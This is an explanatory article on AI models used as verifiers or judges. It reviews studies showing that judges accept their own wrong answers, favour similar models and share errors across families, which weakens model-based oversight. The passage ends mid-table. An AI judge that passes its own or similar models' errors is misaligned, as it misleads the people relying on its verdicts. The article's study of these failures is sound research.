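# When an AI Model Grades Work It Could Not Do Itself: Errors Shared by Generator and Verifier

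## How a model grades work without an answer key

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make mistakes when they answer questions, write proofs and write computer programs. Paying people to check the output is slow and expensive, so developers often have a model do it. One model, the generator, produces the work. Another, the verifier, which some researchers call a grader or judge, receives the problem and the work and returns a verdict of correct or incorrect. The same model can also do both jobs, checking its own answer in a fresh conversation.

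A verifier has no answer key, so it has to work out from the problem itself whether an answer is correct, rather than compare it with a known solution. Researchers who study verifiers have the key, but they use it only afterwards, to score the verdicts. Many verifiers write out some reasoning before giving a verdict, and Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, call these generative verifiers. They tested 15 models as both generators and verifiers. A developer may use the verdicts to throw out bad answers, pick one of several candidates, have the generator try again, or choose material for training the next model.

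In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 machine-written manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). DeMillo and Lipton argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) that human attention cannot keep up with proofs at that volume. The same shortage of qualified readers makes it tempting to have another model judge the work instead, in both mathematics and software.

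### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes as correct, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be high even for a useless verifier. If a generator gets 90% of its problems right, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. The accept-everything verifier scores 50% on that measure, the same as a coin toss. But balanced accuracy treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. A verifier that accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 35% of wrong ones scores 65%, and so does one that accepts 35% of correct answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones, but the first lets through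 65% of the errors and the second 5%.

In practice, verifiers can perform little better than chance. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six openly available models answer questions about medical images and then grade their own answers. The models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers on average, and their balanced accuracy ranged from 52% to 60% across the five sets of questions (chance is 50%).

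A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that are correct, which Zhou and colleagues estimated from 64 attempts per problem. As problems get harder, a model's pass rate falls from high to near zero, and the range of difficulty where this happens is its competence frontier. A verifier working beyond its own frontier is judging answers to problems it would almost never solve itself.

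### A hundred answers

Suppose a generator produces 100 answers, 60 of them right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right ones. The share of accepted answers that are right then depends on the verifier's false acceptance rate.

| False acceptance rate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54 | 12 | 54 of 66 (82%) |
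| 70% | 54 | 28 | 54 of 82 (66%) |
| 90% | 54 | 36 | 54 of 90 (60%) |

Without a verifier, 60% of the answers are right, so checking adds 22 percentage points in the top row, 6 in the middle row and none in the last, where the verifier accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call this difference verifier gain. It is also the improvement a developer can hope for from rejection sampling, in which the generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues tested rejection sampling on 144 pairings of 12 models, and the predicted gain tracked the real one more closely with ten attempts than with three. When the generator and verifier are the same model, the gain measures what researchers call the generation-verification gap, which is how much better the model is at checking answers than at producing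 them.

False rejections reduce the number of accepted answers. A much stricter verifier that accepts 45% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones passes 27 right and 6 wrong, so 82% of the answers it accepts are again right. But it accepts only half as many, so the developer pays for more attempts to collect the same number. For a given mix of right and wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are right depends only on the ratio between the two acceptance rates.

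A verifier's accepted answers are also less reliable on hard problems, because the generator gets more of them wrong. If only 10 of the generator's 100 answers are right, the better verifier, with a false acceptance rate of 30%, accepts 9 right answers and 27 wrong ones, or three wrong answers for every right one. At a rate of 70%, it would accept 63 wrong answers, or seven for every right one. These ratios are optimistic because they assume that the verifier recognises right answers as often on hard problems as on easy ones, and Zhou and colleagues found that it recognises them less often.

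### When checking is easier than solving

People trust verifiers partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. It takes some searching to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only one multiplication to check 83 and 97. Solving an equation may take a page of algebra, but the solution can be checked by putting it back into the equation. Anyone can check a filled-in Sudoku grid without knowing how to solve one, by confirming that every row, column and box holds each digit once and that the printed clues are still in place. In *RLVE* (2025), a paper on training models with automatically checkable tasks, a program makes a puzzle by blanking out cells in a finished grid and scores the model's solution by the rules, so nobody has to write a Sudoku solver.

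In each of these cases, the answer can be checked on its own. When it can't, some extra material can make a check possible. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) compares this material to a certificate in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the work they require. A certificate allows the answer to be checked quickly, even if the certificate took a long time to find.

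On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He made it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) describes it as almost unreadable. But the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after several proof checkers, some written by unrelated programmers, had accepted it and two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement. This check was external because its result did not depend on any model's judgment.

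Most work comes without a formal proof that a computer can check. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted four days after the release of OpenAI's October results that 42% of them came with a complete Lean proof. At that point, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when a question has many correct answers, the generator needs to find only one of them, while the verifier must be able to judge whatever answer it is given. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

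The advantage also fades when the answer contains nothing the verifier can test. If the question is who signed a certain treaty, the verifier cannot check a proposed name by calculation or against a rule, and a model that didn't know the fact when answering won't know it when checking. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from checking on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on general knowledge and specialist science, where, they write, checking takes essentially the same knowledge as answering. Reading a detail in an image is similar. If the question is which lung shows a shadow, the verifier knows from the answer "left" what to look for, but it still has to read the scan, just as the generator did. Jin and colleagues took questions about medical images that a model had answered wrongly and had the same model answer them again without seeing its earlier answers. In 79.0% of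 cases the new answer was the same as the earlier mistake or compatible with it.

Even in mathematics, verifiers often fall back on solving the problem again. Zhou and colleagues read through verifiers' reasoning and found them writing their own solutions and comparing those with the answers they were grading. If the verifier's own solution is right, the comparison gives the right verdict. If it is wrong, the verifier rejects a correct answer, and it also rejects most wrong answers, though for a bad reason. It accepts a wrong answer when its own mistake leads to the same result. Unrelated mistakes in a long calculation would rarely match, although two random wrong picks on a four-option multiple-choice question agree one time in three. Matching mistakes may not be rare when two models have the same gap in their training, or when a model grades its own work.

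A model can sometimes recognise a fact that it cannot recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish this factual gap from a computational one, as in Sudoku, and an aesthetic one, where a model prefers better writing than it can produce. To study the factual gap, they trained eight small and mid-sized models on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. At intervals they asked the models for the cure and also asked yes-or-no questions about true and false cures. Every model learned to answer the yes-or-no questions first, and for a while some scored well above chance on them while hardly ever producing the cure. When retrained on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but continued to confirm the old one as well.

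The small gains that Lu and colleagues saw on knowledge questions may differ from this result partly because the two studies got their wrong answers from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false candidates themselves, and note that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". Lu and colleagues used wrong answers that models had given, which are presumably harder to reject.

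Whether checking work is easier than producing it depends on the task. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and concluded that models found errors more easily than they avoided them only on certain tasks. One was the Game of 24, where the player must reach 24 from four given numbers and anyone can check the arithmetic. Another was listing politicians born in New York, where a verifier can check each name separately. Later results are somewhat more favorable to checking. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded the individual steps of their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems, and they agreed with human annotators on a larger share of steps than they had got right as solvers. A verifier that accepted every step would score exactly the share of steps that were right, so a higher score means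 the models rejected more bad steps than good ones. The score doesn't show how many bad steps they still accepted.

### Why a wrong answer passes

A high false acceptance rate can have three quite different causes, and the rate alone does not tell them apart.

The verifier may be lenient, marking answers correct too readily whichever generator wrote them. Testing for this requires wrong answers from many generators. A lenient verifier passes a large share of the wrong answers from each one, and usually most of the right answers too.

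A verifier may pass a wrong answer because the error is hard for anyone to spot. Almost any verifier would overlook a subtle error, such as a missed case in an otherwise clean argument. The evidence comes from giving the same wrong answer to many unrelated verifiers and seeing whether they all pass it.

The verifier may instead accept a mistake because it would have made the same one, where a different model of similar ability would have caught it. This cause is the hardest to establish because the only evidence for it is that the verifier accepts more of the generator's mistakes than leniency and difficulty can explain.

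Suppose model A accepts 70% of its own wrong answers and 50% of model B's. A may be worse at detecting its own errors, or its errors may just be harder to detect. Having B grade the same answers can distinguish these explanations. If B also accepts 70% of A's wrong answers and 50% of its own, the difference lies in the answers. If B instead accepts 50% of A's wrong answers and 70% of its own, each model is worse at detecting its own errors.

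Jin and colleagues did this on a larger scale. Each of the six models graded wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. The researchers' statistical model accounted for differences in how permissive the verifiers were and how easy each generator's errors were to accept. All six models still showed an own-error effect, meaning they were more likely to accept a wrong answer because they had produced it themselves.

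That design corrects for how deceptive a generator's errors are overall, but not on each question, so some doubt remains. A model's wrong answers are concentrated on questions it cannot do, and it is also likely to verify answers to those questions poorly, whoever supplied them. It may therefore pass a wrong answer because it cannot judge the question, or because it shares the specific mistake. To tell these apart, researchers have to give the verifier several different wrong answers to the same question and see whether it passes all of them or mainly the one it would have given itself.

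## Experiments on whether models accept their own errors more readily

Jin and colleagues had six models grade their own and one another's wrong answers to 4,646 questions about medical images. The audit covered 20,394 wrong answers and produced 122,364 verdicts.

The statistical model that corrected for lenient verifiers and easily accepted errors was a mixed-effects model. It also corrected for the dataset and made smaller adjustments for each question, each answer, and each verifier-question pair.

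Jin and colleagues report the remaining own-error effect as an odds ratio. The odds of acceptance are the number of acceptances divided by the number of rejections, so a verifier that accepts half of other models' errors has odds of 1. That verifier would accept 70% of its own comparable errors at the smallest odds ratio they found, 2.32, and about 90% at the largest, 8.53.

The table gives the odds ratio for each model. The last two columns come from a smaller follow-up with 1,200 answers, half of them right. They show, in percentage points, how much more often each verifier accepted its own answers than other models' answers.

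| Verifier | Odds ratio, own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |

The models also accepted their own right answers more readily. The average increase in acceptance was 17.6 percentage points for wrong answers and 10.5 for right ones. Jin and colleagues conclude that a general preference for a model's own output cannot explain the whole effect. The evidence for this is weaker than the odds ratios suggest, because the gap between wrong and right answers is clear for Gemma, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT but close to zero or reversed for the other three models. The two analyses also differ on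 which models are most affected. MedGemma has the highest odds ratio but a below-average gap in percentage points.

A verifier that solves the problem again and compares results will tend to agree with its own earlier answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. It may therefore accept more of its own right answers without favoring its own work.

Questions that a model can neither answer nor judge could still distort the result. The adjustment for each pairing of verifier and question partly addresses this, and the dataset averages more than four wrong answers per question, so answers to the same question can be compared. But the statistical method assumes that these adjustments are unrelated to who wrote the answer. That assumption fails here, because a model contributes wrong answers only to questions it got wrong. Some of the measured effect may therefore be due to question difficulty.

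### Another model's wrong answer to the same question

Researchers had already run into this problem when studying self-preference, a model's tendency to pick its own output when judging two candidates side by side. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text. They used news summaries, which have no answer key, so a model that preferred its own summary may have written the better one.

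*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with one right answer: mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions from a broad exam called MMLU, and short programs. The 11 judges came from three families of open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2. Each judge compared its own answers with those of seven other models, which were the same for every judge. It saw each pair in both orders, because judges often favour whichever answer comes first.

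Much of the self-preference was justified. When the largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, preferred its own mathematics answer and only one of the two answers was right, its own was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own in 86% of the mathematics comparisons and 73% of those on MMLU. Models that were better at solving the problems had fewer such cases, but in mathematics and on MMLU they were more likely to choose their own wrong answer when one arose.

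In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge chooses its own wrong answer because it wrote it or because it cannot tell which answer is right. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the better answer the same. If the judge chooses the substitute just as often, authorship does not explain its choice.

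They repeated four earlier sets of experiments this way, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Judges chose the substitute almost as often as their own answer, and this accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. In half of the experiments, the remaining self-preference was no longer statistically significant.

The 2024 result on summaries did not survive the swap for the two models they retested, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On two collections of news articles, GPT-4 gave its own weaker summaries a 49% and a 47% chance of being the better of the pair. It gave other models' weaker summaries a chance that was 18 and 23 points higher. (GPT-5 decided which summaries were weaker, so these labels are themselves a model's judgment.)

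The remaining self-preference is mostly in larger models. On MMLU, the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested, with 3 billion parameters, favoured its own wrong answers over the substitutes by 2.8 points. This excess rose with each step up in size, to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 points, the last for the 72-billion-parameter model. For Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, it was 23.3 points. Large models make few mistakes on these tests, so the two highest figures are based on 50 and 58 questions. The pattern was less regular in mathematics. The largest Qwen model showed an excess of 20.0 points, on just 20 questions, and the two largest Llama models showed none.

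The 89.6% should not reassure anyone relying on a verifier, because the judges still picked wrong answers and would have picked them from another author too. Some of the substitutes also contained the same mistake as the judge's own answer. If a judge accepts an error because it would make that error itself, it will also accept the error from another author, and the comparison then subtracts the shared errors that make checking fail.

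To see whether this mattered, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise. Both texts had the same conclusion, so the remaining preference does not seem to come only from agreeing with it. The judge may be responding to how the answer is written or argued.

These results do not carry over directly to Jin and colleagues' audit, where the verifier graded one answer at a time without a better answer to compare it with. But they make it more likely that question difficulty accounts for some of the audit's odds ratios. The cause matters when choosing a verifier. Almost any other model would be an improvement if the verifier is lenient toward its own writing, but a different model of the same ability may do no better if the question is too hard for it.

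Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before the verdict, and least often when they were models trained to reason at length. Reasoning might help a judge get past its first impression. But when Roytburg and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning with their substitutes, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models tended to favour their own answers more.

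### Hiding the answer and changing the image

As described earlier, when Jin and colleagues hid the proposed answer, had the model solve the problem afresh and compared the two results, most of the new answers repeated the old mistake. Hiding the answer is the obvious remedy for errors that may arise because the verifier has seen a plausible answer.

A stricter measure is how often the second attempt was right. The models corrected 125 of 1,503 wrong answers, or 8.3%. On yes-or-no questions, a second wrong answer must repeat the first, which might inflate the number of repeats. But the models corrected a smaller share of their wrong answers on open questions (7.3%) than on yes-or-no questions (13.9%).

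Hiding the answer made the check less effective. It let through between 83% and 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, compared with 68% to 76% when the same models simply judged the answer in front of them. Hiding the answer removes one source of influence, but the same model still works from the same image and question, so whatever caused the first mistake is still there, and a second opinion mainly adds confidence to the first.

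Another possible explanation is that the verifiers barely used the image. Jin and colleagues tested this by replacing each image with the most similar other image they could find, usually from the same dataset and type of question. If a verifier accepts an answer because of what the image shows, many acceptances should disappear after the swap. However, 66.4% of the mistaken acceptances and 70.4% of the correct ones remained. A separate count in the paper's appendix gives 74.3% and 79.6%, a similar gap. The image therefore affected the verdicts, but nearly as much for right answers as for wrong ones. The test is a little imprecise, because a very similar scan may show the same abnormality.

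They also tried showing the verifier which part of the image mattered, using 194 cases where the dataset identified it. Marking that region lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points and of right answers by 6.4, which is no real improvement in telling them apart. Cropping the image to the region did more harm than good, lowering acceptance of wrong answers by 13.7 points but of right answers by 23.8, although with so few cases that difference could be due to chance.

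Jin and colleagues conclude that a verifier needs an observation that could prove the particular answer wrong, and they built their repair method on that idea.

Models may be especially prone to accepting errors on medical images. In a comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on everyday ones, so the 71.0% that Jin and colleagues found is not typical of models grading their own work.

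### Stronger models checking themselves

Lu and colleagues studied the same question in text, using 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks ranging from Sudoku to specialist science. They told the verifier to act as a teacher marking a student's answer, even when it had written the answer itself.

Verifier gain, their measure of what checking adds, can be written as a formula. Write *a* for the generator's accuracy, *t* for the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and *f* for its false acceptance rate. Then:

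gain = *at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*) − *a*

The gain can never be more than 1 − *a*, the share of problems that the generator gets wrong.

The main comparison covers 21 post-trained models. Gains from verification were smallest when a model checked its own answers, slightly larger when another model from the same family checked them, and largest when a model from a different family did. Models that solved more problems were more accurate verifiers overall. However, they accepted more of their own wrong answers, and more of their own family's, than weaker models did. They accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from other families.

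Lu and colleagues found a similar effect within model families when they compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after further training. Solving accuracy rose by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. Models in both families also became more likely to accept their own wrong answers and gained less from checking their own answers, but they became more useful as verifiers for other families.

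Unlike the medical audit, these comparisons do not hold the wrong answers fixed, so they do not establish that models become worse at recognizing their own errors as they improve. As a model improves, it stops making easy mistakes, and its remaining errors are on harder problems, where any verifier would struggle. The answers it grades from other families still include many easy mistakes by weaker models. A stronger model could therefore accept a larger share of its own errors simply because they are harder to catch.

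Some of the advantage of checking across families probably arises because weaker generators leave more errors to fix. In the earlier example of a hundred answers, the best verifier added 22 points to a generator that was right 60% of the time. The same verifier would add only 6 points to a generator that was right 90% of the time. A strong model checking itself is always checking a strong generator, but when it checks other models, the generator is often weaker. Resemblance between models also seems to matter, since verifiers from other families accepted more wrong answers the more the generator's solutions looked like their own.

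Lu and colleagues offer another explanation. Models trained to reason at length often check their work while solving the problem. Any error left in the finished answer has already passed that check, so a second check by the same model adds little. To test this, the researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". These phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, the two families that gained almost nothing from checking themselves. They appeared in only 1% to 2% of solutions from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which did gain something.

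The pattern fits the explanation, but it is a correlation across four model families that differ in many other ways, and a model can write "wait" without checking anything. Further training made the Qwen2.5 models accept more of their own errors and gain less from checking themselves, even though they almost never use phrases like "wait" afterwards, so something else must have caused that change. A better test would compare the same model with its long reasoning switched on and off, which Qwen3 allows.

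If the explanation is right, a small gain may mean that the model has already done the useful checking, not that it has become worse at checking. The developer would still be paying for a second check that finds little.

### Errors a model misses only in its own reply

In all these experiments, the verifier received the work in a new conversation. A model that has to notice a mistake partway through its own reply has an additional problem that is much easier to fix.

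In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) showed models the same error in two places. For example, if the question is what 1 + 1 equals, the wrong answer 3 appears either at the start of the model's own reply, which the model can then continue, or in the user's message. Tsui checked whether the model ended up with the right answer. He tested 14 open models that had not been trained to reason at length, and also tried adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply.

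| Problems | Error in the model's own reply | Same, followed by "Wait" | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School mathematics | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder mathematics, with errors from real model solutions | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as the percentage by which models' success rate falls when the error is in their own reply rather than in the user's message. In school mathematics, the models succeeded 88.1% of the time with the error in the user's message and 18.3% with it in their own reply, a fall of 79%. The average fall across all models and problems is 64.5%, which does not mean that models miss 64.5% of errors.

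The models could fix most of these mistakes, since they did so when the mistakes appeared to be a user's. Tsui traces the problem to training data. The conversations that developers use to teach models how to respond consist almost entirely of polished answers, and the typical example contains no phrase that signals a correction. When he trained one small model on 5,306 examples that contained corrections, the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Models trained to reason at length, whose training data is full of correction phrases, had little or no blind spot.

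He also intervened inside two small models. For each one, he measured how its internal activity differed between errors in its own reply and errors in the user's message. He then shifted the activity towards the user-message state while the model continued its own reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised success on school mathematics from 1.9% to 31.4%, about half of the 65.2% that the model achieved when the error was in the user's message. Where the text appears in the conversation therefore affects whether the model uses its knowledge.

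This kind of failure cannot explain the results of Jin and colleagues or those of Lu and colleagues. Both groups already ran their verifiers in a new conversation, and Lu's group told theirs that a student had written the answer. If a model still accepts its own error under those conditions, the cause is what it learned in training, and the same model will have the same weakness in another new conversation.

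Tsui's headline figure comes from errors he inserted, most of which the models would not have made themselves. He also tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mistakes they had made naturally. Even when he presented these as the user's in a fresh conversation, the models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. But fixing an error is harder than rejecting it, because the model also has to find the right answer. A verifier might reject some mistakes it could not correct, so the roughly 90% left unfixed may not all be false acceptances.

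### Which models these results cover

Most of this evidence comes from small or older models. Jin and colleagues used some recent ones, including Gemma 4, but only small, open-weight versions. Lu and colleagues included models that reason at length, but also tested no closed commercial systems. The self-preference experiments relied mainly on Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Roytburg and colleagues tested closed models as judges, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but these are well behind today's best.

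A few results cover somewhat newer systems. Tsui measured a blind spot of 41.4% in Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and 52.5% in the older Claude 3.5 Haiku. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images and found some self-preference in all of them. It was weak in GPT-4o and fairly strong in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave its own answers unusually high scores compared with other judges.

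None of these experiments includes the leading models of late 2026, and the trends they found are mixed. Training models to reason has largely removed the blind spot within a single reply. But in the controlled comparisons by Roytburg and colleagues, larger models tended to show a stronger preference for their own wrong answers, so there is little reason to expect that this preference has disappeared in newer models.

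## How far different models share the same errors

When a model overlooks its own mistakes, the usual remedy is to have another model check the work. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, the gains were largest when the two models came from different families. But developers train their models on much of the same public text, so models from rival companies may still make the same mistakes.

Researchers measure how far models share errors by comparing many models' answers question by question. Most use stored answers to multiple-choice tests, which show whether two models make the same mistake but not whether one would accept the other's. Making the same mistake and accepting it are closely linked when a verifier checks an answer by solving the problem again.

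### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For every pair of models, the study measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

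Helm's questions have four options, so two models that both answer a question wrong would pick the same wrong option a third of the time by chance. The average pair did so 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%, but the average pair still picked the same wrong option 42.3% of the time.

After allowing for accuracy and other features, models from the same company were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong. The difference was 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Company names can be a poor guide to which models share errors. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the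 questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

These results suggest that models are converging on the same errors as they improve, but there are less worrying explanations. Some wrong options are nearly right, and a good model may still choose them after it has stopped making careless mistakes. Faulty answer keys would also make better models appear to share more errors. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer marked as correct, and two models make unrelated mistakes. If each model is truly right half the time, then when both are marked wrong, they have chosen the same answer 35% of the time, close to the one third expected by chance. If each is right 90% of the time, the figure is 78%, because most of the matching answers are correct answers to the 50 faulty questions.

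Faulty questions account for some of the most extreme cases of shared error. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong answer. Six of those questions had a wrong answer key or more than one right option, but Bradley considers such faulty questions exceptions. All 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, and on most of these they agreed with each other more than random choice would explain.

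Models also share errors in Fermi estimation, where they make a rough guess at a quantity and have no listed wrong options to attract them. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), an audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those items changed the average error that the models shared by only 5.3%.

Shared errors distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others, the grades overstated the accuracy of most weaker models, especially those from the same company. The grades understated the accuracy of stronger models, because correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong.

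### Measuring similarity between accurate models

Raw agreement between two accurate models is weak evidence that they share errors, because they agree mostly when both are right. If two models with unrelated mistakes are each right 90% of the time, both are right on 81% of the questions, compared with 25% if each is right half the time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) correct for the agreement expected from accuracy alone in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement).

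CAPA first calculates the observed agreement between two models, *o*. Each model gives every option in a multiple-choice question a probability. CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option, then adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. CAPA averages this chance over all questions to get *o*.

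The next step is to work out how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Write *p* and *q* for the average probability that each model gives to the right option, and *n* for the number of options. The expected agreement, *e*, has one part for right answers and one for wrong answers:

*e* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) / (*n* − 1)

CAPA is then the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

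CAPA = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models would, and 1 means they agree completely. Suppose two models agree on 85% of four-option questions. If each is right 90% of the time, the expected agreement is 81.3% and CAPA is 0.20. If each is right half the time, the expected agreement is 33.3% and CAPA is about 0.78.

CAPA is calculated as if unrelated models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options, so one very tempting option makes models look more alike. Faulty answer keys also affect it. In the example with 50 faulty questions, CAPA would be 0.02 for the weaker pair and 0.28 for the stronger pair, although neither pair has any real tendency to make the same mistakes.

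Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, comparing each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models were more alike. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

They also tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Each of 39 models answered 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a 7B model in the same family and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

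The pattern held for all nine judges. After controlling for the generator's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and the share of answers accepted ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. It was weaker for the largest judges but did not disappear.

This is evidence of favouritism, but it does not measure how often judges accept wrong answers. A judge might accept more answers from a similar model because it shares that model's mistakes, or because both can answer the same questions and the judge recognises the right answers. The share of answers accepted combines both effects. Goel and colleagues also note that their result is a correlation, and that proving causation would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

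### Allowing for difficult questions

Models will fail a question together when it is hard for everyone, even if they have nothing else in common. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) therefore re-examined the measures of both Kim's and Goel's groups in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the earlier paper with Kim.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance of a right answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Only correlation that ability and difficulty don't explain counts as excess.

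Allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the excess correlation on the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. For some pairs of models, the excess went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

The models' errors may still be related. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so their measure of difficulty includes how likely models are to choose each wrong option. If every model has learned the same misconception, this method can attribute their shared errors to the question. They demonstrated a related problem by analysing only OpenAI's models. The apparent correlation almost vanished because they had estimated difficulty from the same models they were comparing, and it returned as they added models from other companies. They conclude that the Helm data cannot settle which explanation is right, and prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions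 can explain away any pattern of agreement.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead compares two models' matching mistakes with those of other models on the same question. This comparison shows whether a pair is unusually alike, but it treats a mistake that all the models share as part of the baseline.

For choosing a verifier, how many models share a mistake matters more than why they share it. A third model may help if only two share the mistake, but switching verifiers will not help much if nearly all models do.

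### How many votes a panel is worth

Some developers use several judges and take the majority verdict. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main experiment, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

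Kohli recorded each judge's verdicts as right or wrong and calculated how strongly the errors of each two judges were correlated. The average correlation, *r*, gives the effective number of judges, which is how many independent judges would carry the same information as a panel of *k*:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Nine judges count as nine if their errors are unrelated (*r* = 0) and as one if they always err together (*r* = 1). The average *r* was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, judges with unrelated errors. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

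Kohli repeated the test on two more sets of language questions and on RewardBench, where the judge chooses the better of two answers.

| Task | Average correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
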